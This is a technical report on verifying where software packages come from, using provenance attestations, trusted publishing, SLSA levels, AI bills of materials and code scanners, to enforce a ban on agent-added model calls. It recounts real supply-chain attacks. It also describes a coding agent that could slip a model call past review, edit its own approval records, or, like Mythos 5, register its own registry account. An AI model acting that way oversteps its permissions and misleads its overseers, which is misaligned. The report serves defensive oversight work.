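The hash in a lockfile identifies one exact file but doesn't show where the file came from. To learn what a package does, reviewers usually read its public repository, where the code is easy to follow and has a history. But authors publish a package by uploading an archive, and npm and PyPI don't compare that archive with the public source. Package B's author could keep a repository with no model calls and upload an archive that makes one.

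Attackers have used this gap to distribute malware. Early in 2026, someone published malicious versions of two packages that connect programs to dYdX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Hacker News lists four malicious versions on npm and one on PyPI. The attacker had legitimate publishing credentials, probably from a compromised developer account. They added code that stole wallet credentials to core files that run in normal use. According to dYdX, the copies in its GitHub repository did not contain the malware, so a reviewer reading them would not have found it.

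In July, an attacker stole the publishing token of `mrmustard`, a quantum optics library, and uploaded a malicious version directly to PyPI. Sharma (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, notes that the source on GitHub stayed clean. StepSecurity found visible signs of the May attack on Microsoft's Durable Task package: someone had uploaded three versions within 35 minutes, and Microsoft's repository had no matching tags, releases or build runs.

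A reviewer can read the published package file, which is the code the program will run, but it can be hard to read. Authors often compress published JavaScript into a few very long lines, and Python packages can contain compiled code. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a package file. It gives the reviewer better grounds for reading the source instead.

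### How a build system signs a release

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example maintains package D in a public GitHub repository, and GitHub's build system publishes each release on npm. A release with an attestation goes roughly like this:

1. GitHub starts the release job and gives it a signed identity token. The token contains the repository, the commit and the workflow file, which defines the job.
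2. The job fetches the commit, builds the package and calculates the file's hash.
3. The job creates a one-time signing key and sends its identity token to Sigstore, a free public signing service. Sigstore checks the token and returns a certificate that ties the key to that repository and workflow for about ten minutes.
4. The job signs a statement containing the file's hash, the source and the builder. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log, which makes later tampering detectable.
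5. The job shows npm an identity token. If the repository and workflow match the package's settings, npm returns a publishing credential, and the job uploads the file and the statement.

The main contents of the statement, rewritten as plain text, would be:

```text
package:     package-d 1.0.0
file hash:   (the SHA-512 hash)
repository:  example-company/package-d
branch:      main
commit:      (40 characters)
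workflow:    .github/workflows/release.yml
builder:     GitHub-hosted machine
```

Someone who installs D can then check that the signature is valid, that the hash matches the downloaded file, and that the repository and workflow are the expected ones. The command `npm audit signatures` verifies signatures and attestations for the packages in a project. It doesn't check whether D came from the right repository, because npm has no record of which repository the company expects, so the company has to supply that information itself.

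PyPI's version works much the same way, but its usual statement contains only the file's name and hash. The repository, workflow and commit are in the signing certificate, so a checking tool has to read both. PyPI also checks the attestation during upload and rejects it if it doesn't match the publisher the project's owners have approved.

### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing, the last step of the release, controls who can upload a package, while the attestation records what the build system made. Datadog Security Labs describes the trusted publishing settings as a policy that defines who may publish a package to npm and from where. npm gives each release a short-lived credential specific to the workflow, so the project no longer needs a publishing token that someone could steal months later.

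PyPI (2026) describes a theft in which attackers obtained a publishing token through a compromised dependency on the security scanner Trivy. Malicious releases followed for telnyx and LiteLLM, a library for calling many providers' models. Both projects have since adopted trusted publishing.

The method is spreading, but it is mostly optional. npm made it generally available in July 2025, and NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET developers, introduced it that September. Help Net Security's *Microsoft shortens NuGet API key lifetime to improve supply chain security* (2026) reports that NuGet has cut the lifetime of new publishing keys from 365 days to 30 and is urging developers to adopt the method. npm revoked its older, long-lived tokens in December 2025. But maintainers can still create 90-day tokens that skip the second login step, according to The Hacker News' *npm's Update to Harden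 Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026).

Many legitimate packages therefore have no attestation, and a rule that rejected every package without one would block a lot of ordinary software. GitHub (2025) says that npm provenance is unavailable for packages built from private repositories, so a company that keeps D's source private would need another signing system.

Some maintainers have good reasons to publish by hand. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, calls publishing from a maintainer's own computer with strong two-factor login the most secure route for many projects. This method clearly identifies the publisher and avoids a complicated build system, but the release has no signed record of its source from an independent build service. A build system with human approval seems the better choice for a spawning ban, because the reviewer needs to find the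 code as well as the publisher.

### SLSA levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public standard that defines levels for build records. An organisation can use them to specify how strong a record must be.

| Build level | What the producer provides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No build record | Anyone with a publishing credential can upload any file |
| 1 | A record of how the producer built the package | The producer can write a false record |
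| 2 | A record that a hosted build service creates and signs | Code in the build job may be able to interfere with the record |
| 3 | The same, from a service that isolates builds and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | The source may be harmful, or an attacker may control the build service |

The difference between levels 2 and 3 can matter even if nobody steals a maintainer's password. StepSecurity reports that an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The attacker exploited unsafe build settings, poisoned a cache of files that builds reuse, and extracted an identity token from a build machine's memory. Level 3's isolation rules are meant to prevent such interference.

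None of these build levels requires anyone to read the source. A newer part of SLSA separately grades how source code is handled, and its highest level requires two trusted people to agree to each change. That requirement would be more useful for a spawning ban than a higher build level, if the agent doesn't count as one of the two people.

### What a reviewer can do with an attestation

Without an attestation, a reviewer of package D has a name, a hash and a description that the agent may have written. An attestation lets the reviewer go from the hash in the lockfile to the exact commit and search it for prompts, web requests and model clients. When the agent releases 1.1.0, the reviewer can compare the two commits and read only the changes, which is usually much easier than comparing two compressed files.

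Provenance also helps with packages from outside the company. If B 3.1.0 has an attestation, the reviewer may find a change called "use a model for difficult text" in its commit history. They could then read the discussion around it and find out whether a setting turns the feature off.

The reviewer should read the workflow file too, because a build job can download code that isn't in the repository and add it to the package. B's attestation also doesn't cover C, which needs its own.

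Tools that run on someone else's server may have no installed file to check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers a report in which OX Security examined software components published for developers and agents. OX found a source owner for 93% of npm packages but only 70% of MCP servers, and found that 67% of the MCP servers ran on the publisher's infrastructure, where customers couldn't verify the deployed code. OX was tracking suspicious components, so these percentages may not be typical of all MCP servers.

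### Accurate attestations for malicious releases

An accurate attestation can still point to harmful code. On 9 September 2026, someone used a maintainer's account to release a malicious version of `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`, an MCP server on npm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the attacker changed the project's release workflow so it would publish unattended. GitHub built the package and Sigstore logged the attestation, which correctly identified the attacker's commit.

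The security company CloudSEK, which investigated the case, described the limitation this way, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The release would have passed `npm audit signatures`. The malicious code was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file and ran when the server started. A reviewer who followed the attestation and compared the commit with the previous release could have found that line and the workflow changes.

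Larger projects have had the same problem. In August, an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a data-caching library with about 127 million weekly downloads, and pushed malicious code to its main branch. According to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, the compromised versions had valid provenance. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a June attack on at least 32 Red Hat packages. The attacker used an employee's account to add commits that bypassed code review, then published the altered packages through the projects' own workflows.

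These attackers had to steal access that an agent maintaining package D already has. If the agent can add code to the main branch and start a release, it can put a model call in D and get a valid attestation for the release without forging anything or even intending to break the ban. An agent that starts without any access might also manage this, since Mythos 5 registered its own PyPI account.

An attestation would not identify B 3.1.0 as a problem either, because its maintainers added a model feature openly, built the release from public source and published it in the normal way.

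### The npm flaw disclosed in October 2026

A company also has to be careful about how it identifies a trusted repository. Until recently, npm's trusted publishing identified repositories by name, and a name can pass to a new owner. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository without updating npm, someone else could sometimes claim the old name and gain permission to publish the package.

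The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 npm packages exposed in this way, with over ten million total downloads. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains that GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm did not check it. Bloom demonstrated the attack on one of its own packages. The resulting release had a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository.

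GitHub had already dealt with a related weakness elsewhere, but that change didn't fix npm's check. GitHub (2026) announced in April that identity tokens for new repositories would include permanent numbers in the field that cloud providers use to recognise a build.

Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub stopped replying after 8 July. On 2 October, GitHub announced that a trusted-publishing setting now expires after 48 hours if nobody has validated it. According to npm's documentation, the first successful release ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity.

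GitHub's statement to Help Net Security does not make clear whether the fix covers settings that projects had used before October. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw, and it says that npm's trusted publishing from GitLab, another code-hosting service, has the same weakness. Maintainers should therefore list their settings with `npm trust list` and recreate any that refer to a renamed or moved repository. Bloom has not named the affected packages, so users have to check that each attestation contains the expected repository.

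People are unlikely to make that comparison by hand for every installation. Bloom estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and nearly 350 on a developer's machine, excluding transitive dependencies. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) also reports that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. Bloom sells security products and the figures come from its own monitoring, but an automatic check would be needed even if the numbers were much lower.

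### The agent-framework releases of November 2026

On 17 November, someone published two malicious versions of `agent-framework`, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, which has around 190,000 downloads a month. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the exposure between 20:35 and about 21:20 UTC. The malicious code stole cloud and build-system credentials whenever Python started, even if no program used the toolkit.

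Researchers cited in IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* say the releases came from the real PyPI publisher assigned to Microsoft. How the attacker gained publishing rights is unknown. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) found no explanation in the security companies' reports. It also doesn't mention whether either release had an attestation. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* cites, as unconfirmed, a press suggestion that the attacker had an administrator's GitHub account.

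The missing detail affects whether a provenance check could have blocked the releases. If the attacker uploaded the files with a stolen token, the files probably had no attestations, and a check could have blocked them if earlier releases had attestations. If the attacker controlled Microsoft's repository and build, the releases could have had valid attestations, and only a review of the source would have helped.

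The attacker published the second version after PyPI had quarantined the first, so the quarantine did not end the attacker's access. A company should therefore stop trusting the publisher, as well as the bad version, until someone explains the breach.

Microsoft closed the toolkit's GitHub repository during its investigation, and ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that the repository had no reopening date at the end of November. An attestation for an older, clean release would still have identified a commit, but the public could no longer read that commit. A company that relies on attestations should save a copy of the source when it approves a package.

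### A policy for the invoicing program

A rule that "every package must have a valid attestation" would accept package D with a model call in it. The company needs to decide which repositories it trusts and how it will know that a person approved the source. Its record for D might look like this:

```text
package:         package-d
repository:      example-company/package-d
repository ID:   (GitHub's permanent number)
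workflow:        .github/workflows/release.yml
branch:          main
human approval:  two named employees may give it
```

The automatic check compares these values with D's attestation. It then looks up the commit on GitHub, because the attestation doesn't contain review records. The commit should be on the protected main branch, and a named employee should have approved every change since the last accepted release, including changes to the workflow. The employee must approve the final version, since the agent could otherwise add a model call after the review. The agent must not be able to edit the record or change the branch's protection.

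npm's settings need similar care. They tie a package to a repository and a workflow file but not to a branch, as SafeDep's *Trusted Relationship* points out. A workflow on an unreviewed branch could therefore publish a release. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* recommends filling in npm's optional environment name. The project can then configure that environment on GitHub to accept releases only from its protected branch.

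Staged publishing, the npm feature that holds each release until a maintainer approves it, became generally available in May 2026. @IT's *「悪意あるnpmパッケージをインストールさせない」 GitHubが発表した2つの防止策* (2026) explains that it also covers trusted publishing and that the maintainer needs two-factor login to approve a release. The company should still keep the commit check, because the maintainer may approve a release without having read the source.

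For packages from other organisations, the company can't insist on its own approval process. It can list the expected repository and have one of its reviewers read the commit. The possible results call for different responses:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| No attestation, and earlier releases had none | Inspect the published file |
| No attestation, although earlier releases had one | Block it and ask the maintainers why |
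| Valid attestation from an unexpected repository | Block it until someone confirms the change |
| Expected repository, but nobody has reviewed the commit | Review the commit for model calls |
| Expected repository and reviewed commit | Accept the origin and apply the program's rule on model calls |

The second response will produce some false alarms, just as pnpm's similar rule blocked a hand-published `semver` fix. It will need the same narrow exceptions.

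### Reproducible builds

Even a careful provenance check depends on the build system having recorded its work correctly. A reproducible build removes much of that dependence. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets the same file, byte for byte.

To check package D, the company would fetch the commit from the attestation, build it on a separate machine and compare the new file's hash with the one in the lockfile. If the hashes match, the published file contains what the source and build instructions produce. The comparison would expose a build service that had secretly added a model call. It can also be done without an attestation if the maintainers say which commit they used. A rebuild of the `mrmustard` release from its clean source would not have matched the file on PyPI.

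Two builds of the same source often differ even when nobody has tampered with them. The build may record the current time, put files in a different order or use a newer compiler. Developers can set a constant time and file order, and pin the versions of the build tools. This may take very little work for a simple JavaScript package but can be much harder for a Python package with compiled parts. If the hashes differ, the reviewer can unpack both packages and compare their contents, which may show that only a date has changed.

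The second machine should not share the first one's caches or credentials, because a poisoned file could then affect both builds. Using a different organisation's machine is better still. Google's OSS Rebuild project already rebuilds some popular open-source packages, so a company may not have to do all the rebuilding itself.

A company probably can't rebuild all 431 packages in the invoicing program for every change. Agent-published packages are a sensible place to start, since the company can require the agent to make them reproducible from the first release. If the agent put a model call in D's source, every rebuild will contain it, so a reviewer still has to find it there.

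## Software bills of materials and AI usage

A reviewer who finds the model call in package B needs somewhere to record it, or the next reviewer will have to find it again. One option is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components. Many companies already produce SBOMs to quickly check which of their programs contain a newly discovered vulnerability. An ordinary SBOM lists packages but not the model calls they make. An AI-BOM extends the list to models, model services, datasets and agent components.

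### How a tool makes an ordinary SBOM

SBOM tools often start with the lockfile. They copy each package's name, version and hash, look up details such as the licence, and record which packages depend on which. The `npm sbom` command does this for npm. Other tools start with the built program and look for files that identify known packages. They can find a package that someone copied in by hand, but may work poorly if the build has merged hundreds of packages into one compressed file.

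Either method should list A, B and C for the invoicing program, with a link from B to C, as the lockfile already does. The SBOM doesn't record the model that C calls, where the text goes, or whether C calls the model for every address or only for messy ones.

The link doesn't even prove that B calls C. The tool copied it from B's list of dependencies, and packages sometimes list dependencies they no longer use. A program can include a model client that it never calls, as with LlamaIndex's starter bundle.

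The opposite mistake, missing a model call, is more serious for a spawning ban. If B contacts the provider with its own code, the SBOM lists B but no model client. The SBOM is still complete by the ordinary rules, because it lists every package.

### Fields for models and services

The two most common SBOM formats are CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines CycloneDX 1.7. SPDX 3.0 became a formal specification in March 2025 as OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX)* (2025). SPDX (2026) announced a first release candidate of version 3.1 in January 2026, but it is for testing and its fields may still change.

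| What to record | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A component of type `machine-learning-model`, with its name, version and, if it has one, package address (`purl`) | An `AIPackage`, with its version, package address and download location |
| An external service | An entry under `services`, with its name and provider | No profile for services in 3.0; a Services profile in the 3.1 candidate |
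| The service's address | `endpoints` | An external reference in 3.0 |
| The link to the package that uses it | An entry under `dependencies`, with `ref` for the package and `dependsOn` for what it uses | A `Relationship` of type `dependsOn`, with `from` and `to` |

CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* mostly covers models that someone can download. Its main example identifies a model on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, by its exact commit. A model that runs only on a provider's server has no file to download. An invoicing company that uses one could record its name but not a hash of its contents, so the service entry matters more than the model entry.

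CycloneDX describes services as external APIs that the software may call, and a service entry can include the type of data sent and its direction. Entries for a payment company and a model provider use the same fields. CycloneDX 1.7 has no standard field that marks a service as a model service, so tools add their own labels.

One such tool is xgrep, from the security company Mondoo. According to Mondoo's *Generating an AIBOM*, it labels each item by type, such as provider library, agent framework, model or service, and records the file and line where the code reaches the service. It also distinguishes importing a client from using one, so it adds a service to the bill when code creates a client with LangChain's OpenAI class, but not when code only imports the class.

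### A record for packages A, B and C

Here are the main parts of a CycloneDX record for the invoicing program. The model and provider are invented, and the last property uses Mondoo's label for the call's location.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "components": [
    {"type": "library", "bom-ref": "a",
     "name": "package-a", "version": "1.4.2"},
    {"type": "library", "bom-ref": "b",
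     "name": "package-b", "version": "3.0.5"},
    {"type": "library", "bom-ref": "c",
     "name": "package-c", "version": "5.2.0"},
    {"type": "machine-learning-model", "bom-ref": "model",
     "name": "example-model"}
  ],
  "services": [
    {"bom-ref": "service",
     "name": "Example model service",
     "provider": {"name": "Example Provider"},
     "endpoints": ["(address of the provider's API)"],
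     "authenticated": true,
     "x-trust-boundary": true,
     "properties": [
       {"name": "aibom:evidence",
        "value": "package-b/parse.js:88"}
     ]}
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    {"ref": "a", "dependsOn": ["b"]},
    {"ref": "b", "dependsOn": ["c", "service", "model"]},
    {"ref": "model", "dependsOn": ["service"]}
  ]
}
```

An ordinary SBOM would contain the three libraries and the links from A to B and from B to C. The rest comes from the AI-BOM. `authenticated` means the service requires a key, and `x-trust-boundary` means data leaves the part of the system the company controls.

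A bill can easily omit the link from package B to the service. Mondoo's tool links a client library to its service and a model to both, so its bill would connect client library C to the provider. A reviewer would have to work out from the recorded file and line that B makes the call. If five packages in a program use C, an explicit link from each caller to the service would save the reviewer a lot of time.

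The record also depends on which files the tool reads. The code in the invoicing company's own repository doesn't call a model or import C. Mondoo's tool lists AI libraries that the code imports and ignores lockfile entries that the code doesn't use, so a scan of the repository alone could produce an empty AI-BOM while the ordinary SBOM lists C. The company needs to install the packages before the scan, include their files in it and combine the result with the ordinary SBOM. xgrep can write both inventories to one file.

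Someone still has to add what the tool can't determine, such as that B calls the model only when B's own rules fail. This can go in another property, or in the allowlist entry if the company keeps an allowlist.

### Comparing the bill before and after a change

A company can use these records as a gate, an automatic check that stops a change if it introduces a new model, model service or agent component without approval. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) mentions a similar use, in which organisations match SBOM data against their own lists of approved and unapproved software. A gate for the invoicing program could work like this:

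1. **Generate two bills.** Use the same tool, version and settings for the last approved state of the project and for the proposed change, and install the packages in both.
2. **Match the entries.** Match packages by name and registry, services by provider and address, and models by name and version.
3. **List what is new.** Include new links and changed addresses as well as new entries.
4. **Look for an approval.** An approval should name the project, the package that makes the call, the service and the permitted use.
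5. **Block anything left over.** The agent can then remove the package or ask a named employee for approval.

The gate should ignore serial numbers and dates when it compares the two files. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* recommends a new serial number for every bill, even if the software hasn't changed, so two bills for the same program will usually differ.

The tool's version matters because a newer release may recognise more providers. If the company compared last year's bill with one from this year's tool, old calls could look new and the agent could be blamed for them. CISA's minimum elements now include the tool's name and version, which makes this mistake easier to spot.

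| Change to the invoicing program | New in an ordinary SBOM | New in an AI-BOM that covers installed packages |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds A, which brings in B and C | A, B and C | The same, plus the model and its service |
| B 3.1.0 starts to use C, which another package had already brought in | B's version and a link from B to C | The same, plus a link from B to the service |
| B 3.1.0 contacts the provider with its own code | B's version | The same, plus the service if the tool recognises the request |
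| B 3.1.0 sends text to its author's server, which calls a model | B's version | Usually only B's version |
| The agent adds a build step that starts another coding agent | Possibly the reusable step | The coding agent and its provider's service |
| The provider puts a new model behind the same name | Nothing | Nothing |

In the second row, a gate that checked only for new services would let the change through if the company had already approved the service for another package, so approval should cover the link as well as the service. In the last row, B still makes the same kind of call, so a general ban on model calls needs no new decision. However, an approval for one particular model would be out of date, and the bill wouldn't show that. Mondoo's tool records a version if the code requests a dated release of a model, but not if it uses a general name such as `gpt-4o`.

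The build step in the fifth row adds no package to the program, so a lockfile review would miss it. Mondoo's tool recognises several steps that run coding agents on GitHub, including Claude Code and Codex. It also recognises some direct commands that start an agent, if the build step supplies a key from the repository's stored secrets. It does not list the same command in an ordinary script, so a company with a spawning ban would probably want to search for those commands itself.

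An unreviewed model service in the first approved bill will also pass every later comparison, so someone has to review that bill in full. After that, the gate should always compare new bills against the last approved one, not just the previous commit, which may have bypassed the check. As with an allowlist, the agent must not be able to edit the approved bill or the tool's settings.

The tool won't be able to read some packages, perhaps because they contain compiled code. The bill should list these as unknown, and a strict gate would hold them until someone inspects them. If the gate treated a missing service entry as proof that a package makes no calls, it would pass packages because the tool couldn't read them.

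CycloneDX 2.0, announced for autumn 2026, may suit agents better than current versions. It will have fields for what an agent is allowed to do, which tools it may call and where it needs human approval, and separate fields for what the finished system does. An agent will be able to fill in the second set itself, which could save work. But a company enforcing a ban should have an independent tool or person check those entries, since an agent can't report a call it doesn't know about.

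### What CISA and the G7 agencies ask for

CISA and 17 partner organisations published the current minimum elements for SBOMs on 29 July 2026. These elements replaced a 2021 list and apply to all software, including AI systems and online services. The new fields include a hash and licence for each component. None of the fields describes what a component does, so an SBOM can include all of them and still omit the model call in B.

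The new list should at least make C harder to miss. The 2021 version required only top-level (direct) dependencies. The 2026 version asks for all components, including transitive ones, with "no minimum depth", according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*. FOSSA's *CISA Releases 2026 Minimum SBOM Elements* says a customer who doesn't find a vulnerable component in an SBOM should be able to conclude that the software doesn't contain it, so "no minimum depth" shouldn't be read as permission to stop early. A customer could reason the same way about a known model client such as C, but not about a model call that B makes without such a client.

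However, the guidance has no test that would reveal a missing component, as the title of TechInformed's article suggests. It is also voluntary. CISA says the elements create no new requirements and only describe what organisations should request and produce.

The G7 countries' cyber security agencies released a separate list for AI systems in May. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) treats it as an addition to the ordinary SBOM and divides it into seven groups, covering the bill itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The most useful entry for a spawning ban is "system data flow", in the group about the system as a whole. Its examples include the APIs of external services the system uses and the protocols agents use to communicate with each other.

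A company that filled in this entry fully would have to disclose that the invoicing program sends text to a model provider. But the entry can be a link or a written description, and a gate can't easily compare two paragraphs of text. A company that wants to automate the check should put the same information in the CycloneDX service and dependency fields.

The guidance also covers only AI systems, and the invoicing company may not know that it has one. The company's developers would have no reason to consult a list for AI software until someone finds the call in B, so companies need to scan ordinary programs for model calls too.

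These elements are not mandatory either. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), ANSSI expects the document to change as the technology develops. In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), Morgan Lewis suggests that it could still become a reference for contracts, purchasing and incident response. That seems likely, because buyers who want to ask about model calls can copy its wording instead of writing their own.

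### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements on the EU market to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. Annex I requires the SBOM to cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". For the invoicing program, that minimum would include A and `tax-rates` and leave out B and C.

A manufacturer can do more than the Act requires, and CISA's newer guidance gives it a reason to. But an auditor shouldn't treat compliance with the Act as evidence that a product contains no model client. The Act doesn't require manufacturers to publish their SBOMs, so a customer may need a contract to see one. If the invoicing company wrote its program only for its own use, the Act probably doesn't apply, since the company isn't putting a product on the market.

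Some vendors of AI-BOM tools cite Article 53 of the EU AI Act as a requirement to keep an inventory of AI components. The text of the article doesn't support this. It applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and its main duties are to:

- keep technical documentation about the model, its training and its evaluation
- give information to companies that build the model into their own systems
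- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. None of the duties requires developers to list the models their applications call. An AI-BOM might help a model provider organise its documentation, but that doesn't concern the invoicing company, which only uses someone else's model.

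The AI Act has a more relevant provision for high-risk systems, such as certain software for hiring or credit scoring. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) note that Annex IV requires documentation of a system's architecture and software components, but that the Act doesn't specifically require an AI-BOM. A developer of a high-risk system would have good reason to record a model call in B, but could do so in another form. An ordinary invoicing program is unlikely to count as high-risk.

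### Why suppliers do or don't provide AI-BOMs

With so few legal requirements, a company often depends on what its suppliers choose to disclose. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AI-BOMs internally, partly because it expects governments to ask for them. Several companies sell tools that create AI-BOMs, and at least two open-source projects also generate them.

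The memo gives several reasons why other suppliers hold back. There is no agreement on the minimum contents of an AI-BOM, so a supplier could spend money collecting data that no customer uses. Customers have trouble asking for the right information, and toolmakers don't know what to build. If every customer wants a different format, the supplier has to prepare similar data several times. Large model developers also tend to treat their training data as a trade secret, and an AI-BOM may have to include information about it.

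Trade secrets are a weaker excuse for nondisclosure under a spawning ban, because the invoicing company needs to know that B calls the model, not how the provider trained it. B's author can disclose the call without revealing anything about the training data.

The memo's proposal would not fully meet that need. Its suggested list for legislators has 21 fields, 12 about datasets and 9 about models, but none for the address of a model service or the package that calls it. Friedman and Leiserson insist that an AI-BOM include a full SBOM, which would list C, but a customer would still have to work out whether anything uses C.

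Their suggested contract wording is more useful. It would require a supplier to keep an inventory of every component in an AI system, including models, tools and services. They also propose letting customers ask specific questions about what a product contains. The US government already does this by requiring contractors to certify that they don't use hardware from three Chinese companies. The invoicing company could ask each supplier whether its product makes any model calls, directly or through its dependencies, and if so, when and to which service. A false answer could be a breach of contract.

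Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for many years and now advises industry on them, so the memo is the work of an advocate. He is still frank about the risk of relying on suppliers' statements. A supplier can keep its inventory private and claim it is complete, leaving the customer with no easy way to check.

Contracts won't help much with free packages. The volunteers who maintain B owe the invoicing company nothing, so the company will probably have to write the record itself. It can inspect B's files to do this, but for a tool that runs entirely on a supplier's server, a contract may be the only way to get the information.

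Even an honest supplier can't list everything an agent will do. Friedman and Leiserson note that a system may create agents while running, give them access to tools and close them when they finish. An AI-BOM can record the framework that makes this possible, but a log is still needed to show which agents ran.

### How complete are bills for published models?

The largest measurement so far covers models rather than the applications that call them. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) took a snapshot of 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face. They kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and used an OWASP tool to generate a CycloneDX AI-BOM for each. The tool fills in the AI-BOM from the model's public page and files. The researchers added nothing by hand, to preserve any gaps in the information.

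The same tool scores each bill out of 100. It multiplies the share of fields present in each category by that category's weight, adds the results and subtracts a percentage if too many important fields are missing.

| Category | Maximum points | Average share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Information about the bill and the model's purpose | 20 | 40% |
| Basic identity and licence | 20 | 81.75% |
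| Model card (training, limits, ethics and similar) | 30 | 19.51% |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% |

The bills' total scores averaged 54.31, and none was above 68.7. About 73% of the bills included a licence, 39% listed a dataset and 17% described the model's technical limits. Several fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in every bill.

When a field is empty 97,940 times, the tool may be at fault as much as the models' pages. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information could affect which fields appear. The scores therefore measure what this tool could produce in one snapshot, and a better tool might find more on the same pages.

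The low average is also less worrying for a spawning ban than it looks, because every bill had the model's name, version and package address, which a gate would use to recognise it. Most of the missing information would help someone judge whether the model is suitable, after the gate has recognised it. The more relevant gap is the field for a model's degree of autonomy, which was empty in every bill, so a gate couldn't use it to tell a simple classifier from a model intended for agents.

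A company should also check what the fields contain. Nearly all the bills had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions, or 0.22%, were more than placeholder text. A gate that only required a "reason for use" field could have the same problem if every agent entered "improves functionality".

The study can't show how often an application's AI-BOM leaves out a model call. Its bills start from a known model, while the invoicing company starts from a program and doesn't know whether it calls a model. The sample also excludes providers' private models, which many applications call. A company could roughly estimate how often its own tool misses calls by generating bills for a few projects whose model calls it already knows, including some inside packages, and counting how many of those calls the tool lists.

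## Scanning package code and observing calls at run time

An AI-BOM can list the model call in package B only after a person or a tool has found it. Few companies can read the code of all 431 packages in a program like the invoicing one, so they need tools to narrow the search. They can use a static scanner, which searches code without running it. They can also use run-time observation, which means running the code and recording which services it contacts and which other programs it starts.

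### The steps of a static scan

Suppose the part of B that calls the model looks like this:

```js
const { Client } = require("package-c");

async function parseWithModel(address) {
  const client = new Client();
  return client.generate({
    model: "example-model",
    prompt: "Separate the street, town and postcode: " + address
  });
}
```

A scan that finds this call has four steps:

1. **Obtain the code.** On an isolated machine, install the exact versions in the lockfile, with install scripts turned off. Scan these files, because the code in a package's public repository may differ.
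2. **Parse it.** The scanner turns each file into a syntax tree, which represents the file's imports, functions and calls. A comment that merely mentions package C then doesn't count as a use of it.
3. **Match signatures.** A signature is a pattern that identifies a known model client or service.
4. **Build a call graph.** This is a map of which functions call which others. The scanner starts where the invoicing program starts and follows the calls through A's cleaning function and `parseWithModel` to C. If it finds a path, the program can probably reach the model call.

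*FIKA* (2026) describes a tool that searches backwards. It builds one graph for a project and all its dependencies, then traces each call to an outside library back to a public function of the project.

Signatures can look for four main clues, and each can also match harmless code:

| Clue | In the example | A harmless match |
|---|---|---|
| Import | `require("package-c")` | A client for an optional feature that nobody uses |
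| Function call | `client.generate(...)` | Sample code that the author left in the package |
| Model name | `"example-model"` | A table of models' prices |
| Service address | None, because C contains it | A link in an error message |

### What vet and Cisco's tool look for

The software security company SafeDep makes an open-source scanner called vet. According to SafeDep's *Shadow AI in Code*, vet builds call graphs and matches function calls against built-in signatures. It supports Go, Python and JavaScript. Its AI signatures include those for the OpenAI and Anthropic client libraries and the agent frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. For each match, vet reports the file, line and call.

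Glama's *xBOM*, a copy of vet's documentation, explains the signature format. Each signature is a short list of function calls, and a wildcard such as `openai.*` matches every call to OpenAI's library. A company could write a signature for a provider that vet doesn't cover, but it would have to contribute it to the project or build its own copy of vet.

The format has no field for a model name or a service address. If B contacted the provider with its own code, vet's general signature for web requests might match, but it would also match a package that downloads exchange rates. A reviewer would have to check where each request goes. Another general signature covers code that starts other programs, which could help find a package that launches a command-line AI tool.

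Cisco's *AI BOM* describes a broader tool with 23 built-in scanners that look for dependencies, models, agents and MCP servers, among other things. Fixed rules find the candidates, a second stage resolves references between files, and a language model confirms or rejects each candidate. The fixed rules are most thorough for Python. In JavaScript they mainly find imports and model names that appear directly in the code, so a scan of the invoicing program would rely more on the language model.

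Cisco's `analyze` command always requires a language model. A company that bans all model calls would have to exempt the scanner or choose another tool. Running the scan with a local model would keep the code on the company's own machines but would still involve a model call.

### Many scanners skip installed packages

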